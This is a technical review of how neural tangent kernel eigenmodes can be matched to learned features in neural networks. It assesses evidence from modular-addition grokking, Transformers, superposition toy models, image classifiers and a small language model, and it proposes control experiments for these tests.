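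The modes in the first block match waves in a and in b. Their overlap with the a family is 27.54 out of 28, so they contain 98% of it. The modes in the second block match waves in a + b and a − b, and their overlap with the sum family is 26.53 out of 28, or 95%. The first block's overlap with the sum family is 0.13, and the second block's overlap with the a family is 0.27. Both are far below the chance level because different families are perpendicular to each other and two of them nearly fill a 56-dimensional block, leaving almost no room for a third.

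These high scores don't show whether the network represents a with waves or treats each value of a separately. The 28 waves in the variable a span every pattern that depends only on a and averages to zero. The indicators "a is 0", "a is 1" and so on, with their means subtracted, span the same space. The overlap score compares spaces, so it would be 27.54 for the indicators too.

The same holds for the sum family, whose indicators are the correct answers. A score of 26.53 therefore means that the modes in the second block contain nearly all the information about which answer is right, including for the 30% of pairs that the network never trained on. The difference family is better evidence for the Fourier algorithm. The correct answer does not depend on a − b alone, so a network that only encoded the answers would not be expected to have modes for it. But squaring the sum of two waves of the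 same frequency, one in a and one in b, produces terms in a + b and a − b in equal amounts.

Individual modes did not match individual waves, because the eigenvalues within a block are nearly equal, so the modes can rotate freely. Lin therefore sorted the directions within the first block by smoothness (how little they change from a to a + 1), then sorted the smoothest half by how little they change from b to b + 1. The sorted directions matched the waves one to one, in order of frequency. A similar procedure along the diagonals worked approximately for the sums and differences.

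The resulting heat map follows almost entirely from the overlap score. Sorting all functions on a circle by smoothness always gives sines and cosines. The procedure would therefore find these waves in any space that contains every function of a and every function of b, whatever network it came from. It also requires knowing that the inputs lie on two circles.

Lin also tried to interpret modes without a list of candidate features. Lin started from a random input vector and used gradient ascent to increase its score on a chosen mode, computing the score with the extension to new inputs described earlier. For a b wave of frequency k, the final input had k peaks, all in the half that encodes b. Someone who knew nothing about Fourier analysis could have identified the variable and the frequency from this input. But Lin had already applied the sorting by smoothness to these modes, so the test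 does not show that a raw mode would be as easy to interpret.

A mode can also match a feature without having any label energy. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the target that contains only products of a wave in a with a wave of the same frequency in b, which makes the target a function of a + b. All the target's energy apart from a constant therefore lies in the sum family. The 56 modes in the first block have no label energy, although their eigenvalues are larger than those of the modes that do. They match quantities that the network computes on the way to the answer, so a ranking by label energy would miss them.

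### The first cliff exists before training

The most serious objection to the match with a and b comes from Lin's own results, since the first cliff is already there in the untrained network. The kernel is simple enough to show why. Write the output for class c as

f_c(x) = Σ_k v_ck h_k(x)², with h_k(x) = w_k · x,

where k now numbers the hidden units. Differentiating with respect to the input weights w and the output weights v gives two kernels for this output, and the full kernel is their sum:

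K_1(x, x′) = 4 (x · x′) Σ_k v_ck² h_k(x) h_k(x′)

K_2(x, x′) = Σ_k h_k(x)² h_k(x′)².

The factor x · x′ in K_1 does not depend on the weights. For one-hot inputs, it counts how many of the two numbers the pairs share: 2 if they are the same pair, 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. With independent random weights, the sum over hidden units is on average proportional to the same count, because h_k(x) and h_k(x′) are correlated only through the weights that both inputs use. The average entries of K_1 are therefore proportional to the square of the count, which is 4, 1 or 0.

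Any pattern u that depends only on a and averages to zero is a mode of this kernel with eigenvalue 31. When the kernel is applied to u, the pair (a, b) itself contributes 4u(a) to the result at that pair. The 28 other pairs with the same a contribute 28u(a), and the 28 other pairs with the same b contribute the sum of u over all the other values of a, which is −u(a). The total is 31u(a). Patterns that depend only on b and average to zero also have eigenvalue 31. A constant pattern has eigenvalue 4 + 28 + 28 = 60, and a pattern that averages to zero along every row and column of the table of pairs has eigenvalue 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The spectrum therefore has one constant mode at 60, followed by 56 modes at 31 and the remaining 784 at 2.

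Lin explains the waves by shift symmetry. Replacing a with a + 1 everywhere leaves the dataset unchanged, and on average it also leaves the untrained kernel unchanged. Waves are modes of any kernel with this property. The untrained kernel has much more symmetry than this, because its average entries depend only on whether two numbers are equal and so stay the same under any reshuffling of the 29 numbers. Such a kernel contains no information about the order of the numbers, so waves describe its modes no more naturally than indicators do.

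Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method with this permutation symmetry cannot achieve a small error on modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. The average kernel above shows why. On a pair outside the training set, regression with K_1 can only combine what it has learned from pairs with the same a and from pairs with the same b, so its prediction is a function of a plus a function of b. No such sum can represent a + b modulo 29, so the untrained kernel cannot do the task even though it has the first cliff.

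Training need not change K_1 much either. For the Fourier solution with random phases and equally many hidden units at each frequency, the average entries of K_1 are proportional to 4, 27/28 and 0, compared with 4, 1 and 0 before. The important change is in K_2, where the squared waves now contain sums and differences. Adding K_1 and K_2 gives the following average eigenvalues per hidden unit, for untrained weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and for trained waves with amplitude 1. Only ratios within a column are meaningful.

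| Pattern | Number of modes | Untrained | Fourier solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3,724 | 899 |
| Depends on a alone or b alone | 56 | 186 | 33.8 |
| Depends on a + b alone or a − b alone | 56 | 12 | 17.1 |
| All others | 728 | 12 | 2.1 |

The untrained column has one cliff after the constant mode, and the Fourier column has two, with the sizes and order that Lin observed. In the untrained network, the sums and differences have the same eigenvalue as 728 other patterns. If small random fluctuations determined the order of these patterns, the 56 modes after the first cliff would score about 2 (56 × 28 / 784) with the sum family, compared with 26.53 after training.

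Any claim that modes show what a network has learned therefore needs an untrained network as a control. The control should have the same architecture, dataset and initial weights as the trained network, with overlap scores computed in the same way. Random vectors cannot replace it, because they lack the structure that the architecture and the data impose on every kernel. In the one-layer network, the match with a and b fails this control, but the match with a + b and a − b passes. The match with a + b and a − b also passes a harder test, a comparison with the network that had memorised its training pairs but not yet grokked, in which Lin did not see the second cliff.

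The control also applies to the gradient ascent test. The b waves in that test come from the first block, so an untrained network would probably produce inputs with similar peaks.

Pracher and colleagues found evidence specifically for waves in a ReLU network trained on half of the pairs for p = 97. They computed the kernel from each pair's gradient for the correct output, then averaged its entries over all pairs with the same answer to get a 97 × 97 table. The table's four leading eigenvectors look like standing waves over the answers, and they became sharper after the network had fitted its training data. These eigenvectors are themselves wave-like, whereas Lin had to look for waves within a larger space. But the averaging removes everything that does not depend on the answer, so the table cannot show whether the network also has modes for a, b or a − b.

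### Key frequencies in a Transformer

A match in a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would be harder to explain with the symmetry argument. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer Transformer trained on modular addition and found that it uses only a few key frequencies, which differ from one training run to the next. Lin trained such a model for p = 29 on half of the pairs, with four attention heads and 256 hidden units in its feed-forward block. A Fourier transform of its embedding weights, which turn each number into a vector, showed two key frequencies, 1 and 12. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, so there are four patterns to match and the maximum score is 4.

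Lin computed a separate kernel for each of several groups of weights and scored the leading five modes of each kernel, plus the next four in two of them. All six sets of modes matched either the sum waves or the patterns cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) and sin(ωa) + sin(ωb) at the key frequencies, with scores between 3.86 and 3.97.

These scores are more informative than the ones for whole families. Indicators of single numbers are spread evenly over all 14 frequencies, so modes built from them would not concentrate on two frequencies. Five random directions within the correct 28-dimensional family would have an average score of 5 × 4 / 28, or about 0.71. This is a much higher baseline than random vectors would give, but it is still far below 3.86.

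Lin's random controls for this experiment lie between 0.10 and 0.16, although the chance level for five modes, four patterns and 841 pairs is about 0.02. The square root of that level is about 0.15, so Lin may have reported norms without squaring them. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The result is weaker in other runs. Lin repeated the experiment with the next four random seeds and stopped each run after 4,000 epochs.

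| Run | Key frequencies | Test accuracy | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96.9% | 4.35 of 8 | 7.34 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 67.0% | 3.43 of 8 | 5.45 of 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 2.70 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 91.9% | 2.30 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 for the unembedding, 4.65 of 6 overall |

The scores range from 2.30 of 6, or 38%, to 3.94 of 4, or 98%. In 22 of the 24 cases the modes contained more than half of the expected patterns. Both exceptions were the second group of modes for the feed-forward block's output weights. If the runs are ranked by their highest percentage, the run with the lowest test accuracy comes last. This fits Lin's suggestion that these networks had not finished converging, but four runs are too few to confirm it.

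Most of these runs had no sharp cliffs either. In the one-layer network the spectrum showed how many modes to keep, but here the number came from the key frequencies, which Lin had already read from the weights. The experiment shows that the expected patterns are largely present among the leading modes, but a researcher who did not know the algorithm would not have known how many modes to keep.

Symmetry does not explain the match at the key frequencies, because it gives no reason to prefer frequencies 1 and 12 to the other twelve. However, the match has not yet passed the full control, since Lin compared the trained Transformer with random vectors and not with its untrained version. The untrained version matters because its initial weights may already favour some frequencies. He et al. prove that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and the one that comes to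 dominate has a large initial magnitude and a well-aligned initial phase. If something similar happens in Transformers, the untrained kernel could score above 0.71 at the frequencies that later dominate. A small initial advantage is unlikely to produce a score of 3.9, but the untrained score would show how much of the match training added.

### Features in superposition

A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, in directions that are not perpendicular to each other. The features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if few are active at once. Superposition is a problem for methods that look for one feature per neuron. Modes might avoid the problem, because they are perpendicular patterns over the data and their number does not depend on the width of a hidden layer.

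Lin tested this in the February 2026 version of the paper, in an experiment that the May 2026 version leaves out. The model, which Elhage and colleagues designed to study superposition, compresses 50 input numbers into a smaller hidden layer and tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

Each input number is one feature, which is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The loss multiplies the squared error on feature i by an importance of 0.8^i, so reconstructing the first few features reduces the loss most. Lin trained models with 10 hidden units at S = 0.3 and S = 0.9, and one with 40 hidden units at S = 0.9, each on 500 data points.

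The flattened kernel for these models has 500 × 50 = 25,000 rows. With 10 hidden units the model has 550 weights, so at most 550 of the eigenvalues can be above zero. In all three models the spectrum dropped sharply at two points. One was at mode 50, the number of features, and the other separated the features that the model could reconstruct from those it could not. To check this, Lin counted the diagonal entries of W^T W above 0.75, and the count equalled the size of one of the two blocks.

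To match the modes to particular features, Lin had to multiply the gradients of output i by that output's importance raised to the power β/2 before computing the kernel. In theory, β should be 1, because minimising the weighted error is the same as minimising the ordinary squared error after multiplying each output by the square root of its importance. With β = 1, the leading modes matched only the most important features. Lin then tried smaller values, and at β = 0.3 the leading modes matched nearly all 50 features one to one, both with and without strong superposition.

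The choice of β greatly affects the kernel. The most important feature is about 56,000 times as important as the least important one. At β = 1, the rescaling changes the relative size of their kernel entries by that factor, while at β = 0.3 the factor is only about 27. Lin argues that nobody knows which value best represents realistic data, since the importances in the toy model are themselves arbitrary. That is a fair reason to try several values, but it doesn't support choosing 0.3 over the others.

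Choosing β freely removes most of the result's value as a test. Lin chose 0.3 because the match to the known true features looked best there. The match was poor at the theoretical value, but this did not count as a failure because β could vary, and it is hard to say what would have. Nobody could choose β this way in a network with unknown features. A fairer test would fix β on one set of models and then report overlap scores on others. The heat maps also have normalised columns, which can make a weak match look as strong as a good one.

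Two findings do not depend on the choice of 0.3. The cliff at mode 50 appears in the spectrum without rescaling, and the match with the important features appears at the theoretically prescribed value. But 50 is also the number of outputs, so the cliff could reflect the architecture rather than the features. The untrained control would help separate these explanations, though Lin shows spectra only from trained networks for this model.

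## Following modes through training

Comparing the trained network with the untrained one shows which matches between modes and features arose during training, but not when. To find out when, one can repeat the decomposition at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In Lin's one-layer network for modular addition, the first block of modes is present from the start, but the second comes to match the sums only as training proceeds. Checkpoints can show whether such a block forms before, while or after the network generalises.

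### Comparing kernels from different checkpoints

The inputs must stay the same throughout, because eigenvectors computed on different inputs cannot be compared entry by entry. It is best to fix two sets, one of training examples and one of held-out examples, and to run the same steps on each:

1. Compute the kernel and its leading modes at every checkpoint, starting with the untrained weights.
2. Record the trace, then divide the kernel by it. This removes growth in overall scale and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.
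3. Divide the modes into groups at the gaps in the spectrum, and link each group to the group at the next checkpoint with which it has the highest overlap score.
4. Compute each group's overlap with the candidate features and its share of the target's energy.

Pracher and colleagues instead remove scale by dividing each entry of their 97 × 97 table of answers by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries. This also removes differences in strength between answers, so it can change the eigenvectors. They then follow single eigenvectors backwards from the last checkpoint, pairing those with the largest absolute overlap and choosing the signs so that the curves stay continuous. Matching the whole subspace is safer for modes with nearly equal eigenvalues.

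Following modes by rank alone can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a kernel has two fixed eigenvectors. One matches a feature, and its eigenvalue is 1 at epoch 0 and grows by 1 every epoch. The other has a constant eigenvalue of 3.5. The overlap between the top mode and the feature is 0 through epoch 2 and 1 from epoch 3, although the feature's eigenvalue grew steadily. Measuring the kernel's relative strength along the feature avoids this problem. This strength is u^T K u / tr K, where u is the unit vector of the feature's values on the inputs. Computing it doesn't require matching modes between epochs or choosing how many to include.

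### Stretching towards the labels

As a network fits its labels, its kernel also comes to reflect the label pattern. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) followed this process in several networks. In their simplest example, a six-layer network was trained to classify whether points in a square lay inside a central disc. After some training, patterns that follow the circular boundary appeared among the top modes, while the twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5% to 0.2% of the first.

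The same stretching occurred in VGG19, an image network, when it was trained on CIFAR-10. Its flattened kernel, computed on 100 images, has 1,000 modes. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones, so the effective rank dropped below 10% of its initial value and the top 40 modes came to account for more than 70% of the trace.

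To measure alignment with the labels, Baratin and colleagues used centred kernel alignment. For a label vector y, and after subtracting means from both the kernel and the labels, it equals

A = Σ_i λ_i (u_i · y)² / (‖y‖² √(Σ_i λ_i²)).

Multiplying the kernel by a constant leaves A unchanged. But A depends on both the directions of the eigenvectors and the shape of the spectrum, so it can rise when only the spectrum changes. If two modes hold 80% and 20% of the target's energy, changing their eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 3 and 1 raises A from 0.71 to 0.82 without moving either eigenvector. The cumulative target energy helps distinguish a change in the eigenvectors from a change in the spectrum.

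The alignment A rose during training in all the architectures they tried, and exceeded 0.5 for the layerwise kernels of several intermediate layers. They had expected A to increase steadily towards the output and could not explain why it was relatively low in the very top layers. Alignment was also stronger in deeper networks and at higher learning rates.

Their experiments with wrong labels connect this to generalisation. When many training labels were random, the effective rank on training images stayed low while test accuracy improved, then rose again as the network began to overfit. During the first phase, the kernel was much better aligned with the clean labels of test images than with the noisy labels of training images. In another experiment, they added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary ones. Alignment rose faster and higher on the ordinary digits than on the randomly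 labelled ones, so the kernel stretched first along patterns that many examples shared.

### Silent alignment

The kernel can also align with the target before the loss starts to fall. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. The kernel's eigenvectors change while the kernel is still small, and afterwards only its scale grows.

A two-layer linear network is enough to see how this happens. Let f(x) = a · (Wx), where W holds the input weights and a the output weights. Its kernel is

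K(x, x′) = x^T (W^T W + ‖a‖² I) x′.

Suppose that the data are whitened, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, here 1. Let the target be s(e · x) for a unit vector e. For half the mean squared error, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dW/dt = a (s e − W^T a)^T and da/dt = W (s e − W^T a).

With tiny initial weights, the product W^T a is negligible at first. Dropping it leaves

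d(We)/dt = s a and da/dt = s We.

The sum of We and a therefore grows as e^(st), while their difference shrinks as e^(−st). The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to e stays at its initial size. Before long, We is almost equal to a, both are much larger than the rest of W, and the kernel is close to

K(x, x′) ≈ ‖a‖² [(e · x)(e · x′) + x · x′].

The kernel's eigenvalue along the target pattern is now twice that of any other linear pattern, whereas in a wide untrained network these eigenvalues are nearly equal. From this point in training, q = ‖a‖² follows dq/dt = 2q(s − q), and the kernel changes only in scale.

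For example, if s = 1 and a and each column of W start with squared length 10^(−6), then by t = 3 the ratio of the target's eigenvalue to the others has risen from 1 to 1.99, almost its final value. At that point the output is only 0.0002 times the target, and the loss has fallen by 0.04%. The output reaches half the target at about t = 7.3.

This works only if the initial weights are small. If the squared lengths start at 0.1, the same formulas would give an output about 20 times the target when the ratio reaches 1.99. The error shrinks and the approximation fails long before that, so the kernel changes shape while the loss is falling.

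Unwhitened data cause another problem. If the inputs have covariance Σ and the target is β · x, the early growth is along Σβ instead of β. With variances of 4 and 1 and β = (1, 1), the two directions are 31 degrees apart. The kernel first aligns with the pattern given by Σβ and only later rotates toward the one given by β.

Atanasov and colleagues analyse fully connected linear networks and find the effect experimentally in homogeneous networks with small initial weights and whitened data. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^D for some fixed D. They also find that the effect can be weaker when the data are not whitened. Where the effect occurs, every kernel that matters is a multiple of the final one, which is the condition for regression with the final kernel to reproduce the trained network. The ResNets that Loo and colleagues studied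 suggest that ordinary image classifiers may not meet this condition.

### Modes during grokking

At successive checkpoints, Lin computed the overlap between the sum features and modes 57 to 112 of the one-layer network. The overlap was small at the start and rose smoothly, with the fastest rise around epoch 75, when test accuracy began to jump. It stopped rising around epoch 100, when the jump ended.

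The Transformer's modes also changed gradually while its test accuracy jumped. The overlap between the top five modes of its unembedding matrix's kernel and the sum features at the key frequencies rose smoothly, most steeply near epoch 200, when generalisation began.

These curves are weaker evidence of advance warning than they seem. The sum features include the correct answers to the held-out pairs, so a rise in the overlap partly reflects the network starting to represent those answers. Accuracy changes only when the correct answer overtakes its competitors, but held-out loss might rise and fall as smoothly as the overlap does, so a fair comparison would plot the loss too.

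Ranking the four additional Transformer runs by test accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by how much of the sum features their leading unembedding modes contain. The orders would match by chance one time in 24. Both measurements come from the end of training, so they show that alignment accompanies generalisation, but not whether it comes first.

### Weight decay after the data are fitted

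Pracher and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97. The periodic structure in the normalised table of answers strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was flat for much of that time. Modes can therefore keep forming after a network classifies all its training data correctly.

Their explanation is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. It applies to homogeneous networks, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has D = 2. Differentiating f(cw) = c^D f(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives J w = D f. With the loss taken as half the summed squared error and weight decay of strength μ, the weights follow dw/dt = −J^T r − μw, where r = f − y. Multiplying by J gives

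dr/dt = −(K + Dμ I) r − Dμ y.

If K stays fixed, the error along mode i settles at

r_i = −(u_i · y) Dμ / (λ_i + Dμ).

Some error therefore remains along every mode that the target contains, and it is a larger fraction of the target component for weaker modes. In the modulo-97 run μ was 2.88, so the error would be half of the target component for a mode with eigenvalue 5.8, and about 9% for one with eigenvalue 58. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because the correct answer only needs the highest score.

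The remaining error continues to change the weights, and with them the kernel. For one direction u that the target contains, let y_u be the target's component along it, r_u the error and Λ = u^T K u the kernel's strength. The simplified equations for D = 2 are

dr_u/dt = −(Λ + 2μ) r_u − 2μ y_u and dΛ/dt = −a r_u − 2μΛ.

The coefficient a measures how much correcting the output along u also strengthens the kernel along u. Suppose that y_u and a are positive. After the first fit r_u is negative, so the error raises Λ while weight decay lowers it. They balance at

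Λ = −μ + √(μ² + a y_u).

This is zero for a direction that the target does not contain. The number of updates needed to approach balance is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). If most held-out examples switch to the correct answer at similar values of Λ, accuracy jumps suddenly even though Λ grows smoothly.

The equations assume that a is positive and changes slowly, and that other directions can be ignored, but homogeneity doesn't guarantee either assumption. Weight decay also can't be the only cause of grokking, since Gromov produced grokking without weight decay.

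To test the predicted timing, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. Among those that generalised, the onset time followed the inverse-product rule. It also followed the rule in a sweep of 1,890 small Transformers, even though they are not homogeneous.

But the timing does not show that features changed. Pracher and colleagues cite a proof by Xu, Vardi and Safran that ridge regression, whose features are fixed, can also generalise late, and they note that fixed-feature models can follow the same rule. The fitted boundary between memorising and generalising networks is also weak evidence of kernel growth. The fit puts the starting strength at 0.92818 and the threshold at 0.92849 in scaled units, a difference of about 0.03%, and a separate fitted factor of about 25 stretches the time axis. The researchers inferred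 these strengths from the boundary instead of measuring the kernel, and they caution that the fit does not determine how much the kernel grew.

The paper's best evidence comes from an intervention on 40 pairs of networks trained on addition modulo 97. The two networks in each pair had the same initial weights and data. During the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, one of them had an extra penalty for differences between its normalised table of answers and that of an already trained network. Held-out accuracy reached 50% after an average of 20,200 updates without the penalty and 13,528 with it, more than 10,000 updates after the penalty was switched off.

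This shows that changing the kernel early can make a network generalise sooner. It does not isolate the effect of the Fourier modes, because the penalty acts on the whole table, and Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that it may alter the rest of training in other ways. The trained network's table also contains information about how the 97 answers are arranged on a circle, which the one-hot labels do not. The untreated networks had no penalty, so a third group, penalised towards the same table with the answers shuffled, would help to show whether the arrangement matters or whether any early disturbance of the kernel would have the same effect.

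### The last layer and its readout

Kumar and colleagues argue that a grokking network generalises when it leaves the lazy regime and starts to learn features. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues argue in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) that feature learning starts earlier. They divide a network into an encoder, which produces the last hidden activations, and a readout, the final linear layer. Their main measure of the encoder is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions the activations can be projected onto while a flat boundary still separates the classes. This number fell gradually in modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity. Before test accuracy began to rise, the number had already gone through about 5% to 50% of its total fall on test data and 20% to 80% on training data.

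Chou and colleagues also computed the centred alignment of the last-layer kernel with the labels, separately for training and test examples. Before the grokking networks generalised, their training alignment was well above their test alignment. In a multilayer network that learned to compose permutations, this gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and closed as test accuracy caught up. The gap was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

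They attribute the gap to a readout whose updates favour the training set, but the readout weights do not appear in the last-layer kernel. The gap could equally mean that the encoder has grouped the training examples by label but not yet the test examples. Alignment on training data alone could be a sign of memorisation, as with the network that memorised random labels.

A delayed rise in test accuracy need not involve new modes. Chou and colleagues repeated a known example of grokking in which a network trains on only 1,000 MNIST images and its initial weights are multiplied by more than four. They fitted a new linear classifier to the activations at each checkpoint. Its accuracy fell during the long plateau before generalisation, so the encoder was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay and the decline disappeared.

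### Prediction or accompaniment

The evidence so far supports the claim that alignment accompanies generalisation when the measurement includes held-out examples. Alignment with the training labels is a less reliable sign of generalisation. When Chou and colleagues trained a network with noisy labels, test accuracy fell and then recovered, and during the recovery the last-layer kernel became more aligned with the noisy training labels than with the clean ones. Large changes in the kernel are not a reliable sign either. According to Pracher and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that the kernels of image classifiers changed substantially before the delayed improvement in test accuracy, and that this improvement tracked the geometry of the activations more closely than it tracked the kernel.

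Some evidence suggests that alignment can help cause generalisation. Besides the paired runs, Baratin and colleagues tried a linear regression with one informative feature, ten noise features and 50 examples. At each step they stretched the kernel along the directions with large errors, which lowered the test error compared with ordinary gradient descent. They also proposed a complexity measure, which multiplies the length of each step's weight change by √(tr K) and sums the results over training. It tracked the gap between training and test performance as they varied network width and the share of wrong labels. But the measure uses only the trace of the kernel, so its success is not evidence about the eigenvectors.

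To test whether alignment predicts generalisation, a researcher would fix the inputs, the number of modes and the alignment score on one set of runs, then use checkpoints from before test accuracy starts to rise to forecast when, or whether, other runs will generalise. The other runs should include different random seeds, learning rates and weight decays, as well as networks that never generalise. Otherwise, a score that only rises with training time would seem to predict generalisation.

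The forecast would also have to beat ones that need less computation, such as those based on held-out loss, a linear classifier on the last activations, or the product of learning rate and weight decay. That product already predicts much of the timing in the sweep by Pracher and colleagues. If the alignment score uses held-out labels, the other forecasts should have access to them too, and the outcome should be measured on a further set of examples. The sweep's thousands of memorising and generalising networks would suit this test well if someone computed their kernels at an early checkpoint.

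## Modes in image classifiers and a language model

Nobody has worked out the algorithm that a network uses to classify photographs or continue stories, as researchers have for modular addition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for something that matches a human concept, usually without defining it precisely, while the kernel-based definition in learning theory is precise but "offers limited interpretability". To connect the two meanings, a researcher has to work out what each mode means. They can generate an input that matches the mode, look at the data points that score highest on it, or compare the scores with labels from another source, but any of these methods can give a convincing wrong answer.

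### Drawing a mode

Loo and colleagues drew pictures of modes for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the kernel of the "dog" output on 500 training images and took its top four eigenvectors. For each mode's parameter direction v_i, they then adjusted the pixels of an image x to maximise

cos(v_i, ∇f(x)) = v_i · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the dog output with respect to the weights. At a cosine of 1, the weight change that raises the dog output on x fastest is exactly the mode's parameter direction. Since the sign of a mode is arbitrary, they also minimised the cosine, which gave two pictures per mode.

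For the initial kernel, the pictures looked like pure noise. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, they contained what seemed to be edges of CIFAR-10 classes but were still largely uninterpretable. After 100 epochs of adversarial training, they clearly belonged to different classes. Modes for the other outputs looked very similar.

A mode of the dog output describes where that output responds to weight changes, so a picture of the mode doesn't show the network's typical dog. These modes resemble several classes because a network learns to classify dogs partly by lowering the dog output on images of other things.

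Earlier work had shown that optimising an image to raise a class score in an adversarially trained network tends to make the image look like that class. The resemblance could come from the modes themselves or from how the classifier combines them. The pictures suggest that the modes are already recognisable before any classifier combines them.

The method's cosine ignores the length of the gradient, which is a weakness. In the two-weight network from the worked example, the response of mode 2 is proportional to 2x − x². Among positive inputs, it is largest at x = 1, where the cosine is only 0.32. As positive x shrinks towards zero, the cosine rises towards 0.89, but the gradient vanishes. Maximising the cosine would therefore lead to an input on which the mode has almost no effect. Comparing the picture's score F_i(x) with the scores of real images can reveal this problem.

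The optimisation can also produce noise even when the mode is meaningful. In an ordinarily trained network, tiny pixel changes can have large effects, so a scattered pattern of pixels may reach a high cosine without forming an object. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, so it might make the pictures clearer even if the modes kept the same meaning. Listing the real images with the highest scores would avoid this problem, because it doesn't optimise pixels.

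### Unreadable modes and accurate predictions

Centred models built on the ordinary kernel were mostly more accurate than those built on the kernel with recognisable modes, although the pictures might suggest that ordinary training produces a worse kernel. When Loo and colleagues fitted the models to unaltered images, the kernel with recognisable modes reached 79.65% on unaltered test images, about five points less than the ordinary kernel, and 55.46% on attacked images, 14 points more. When they fitted the models to attacked images, it reached only 57.50% under attack, almost 19 points less than the ordinary kernel.

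These accuracies come from the whole kernel, but the pictures show only the top four modes, so most of the useful information in the ordinary kernel could lie in modes that aren't pictured. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) found that adversarial training strengthens the bias towards learning along the leading modes. The top four may therefore matter more in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

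Alternatively, the ordinary network's leading modes may be useful but follow patterns that people can't recognise. Near-equal eigenvalues would also make the pictures hard to read, because each picture would then show an arbitrary mixture of several modes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the readability of a mode's picture is not a reliable sign of whether the network relies on that mode.

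### Grammar labels in Gemma-3-270M

Text is easier to label than images because software can tag the grammar of each word. Lin used such tags to test modes in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model with 18 layers. The dataset was the sample described earlier, balanced across eight parts of speech. Its 1,024 windows of 64 tokens come from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

The labels describe the next word that the model predicts. Besides the part of speech, the Stanza tagger records properties such as tense and number. Lin kept those that applied to at least 30 windows and 12 distinct words, and dropped any that nearly duplicated another label. This left six properties, for a total of 14 labels.

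In each layer, Lin used Lanczos iteration to find the top 25 modes for the output matrix of the feed-forward block (MLP). That gave 450 modes, each with one score per window. As a baseline, Lin used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Lin applied it to the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output, and also kept 25 directions per layer.

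Lin measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen window with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For each label, Lin used a random half of the windows to choose the best mode and its sign, then measured that mode's AUROC on the other half. Lin did the same for the PCA directions.

The first two columns of numbers below are from the main sample. The last column also counts three further random draws of the dataset.

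| Label of the predicted word | Best mode | Best PCA direction | Layer of best mode | Draws in which modes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 | 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Conjunction | 0.850 | 0.797 | 13 | 3 of 4 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 | 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 | 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 | 13 | 4 of 4 |
| Proper noun | 0.943 | 0.922 | 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 | 13 | 2 of 4 |
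| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 | 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 | 14 | 3 of 4 |
| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 | 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 | 15 | 2 of 4 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 | 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Finite verb | 0.988 | 0.980 | 14 | 4 of 4 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 | 16 | 3 of 3 |

The modes won on 13 of 14 labels in the main sample, losing only on third person. In three further draws, they lost on zero, three and two labels. The last draw had too few infinitives to test that label, which left 55 comparisons in total, and the modes won 49 of them.

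### How large the advantage is

Choosing the best of 450 modes on one set of windows and scoring it on another keeps the choice from inflating the scores, and PCA had the same number of candidates. But 0.5 is too low a baseline for judging the scores themselves. The model's activations contain a lot of information about the next word, so even a random direction through them may score above 0.5, and the best of 450 random directions may do much better. Running 450 random directions through the same procedure would show how much of the AUROC comes from having many candidates.

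The procedure also reveals little about a typical mode. For each label, it finds one matching mode in some layer, so the 14 labels can account for at most 14 of the 450 modes. The remaining modes might match features that aren't among the labels or have no simple meaning.

Most of the margins over PCA are small. The median in the main sample is about 0.03, and the margin for past tense is 0.007. The test half has about 512 windows, of which about 64 have any given part of speech. With these counts, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03 by the usual approximation. Scoring both methods on the same windows cancels some of this error, but a single margin of this size is still weak evidence of a real difference.

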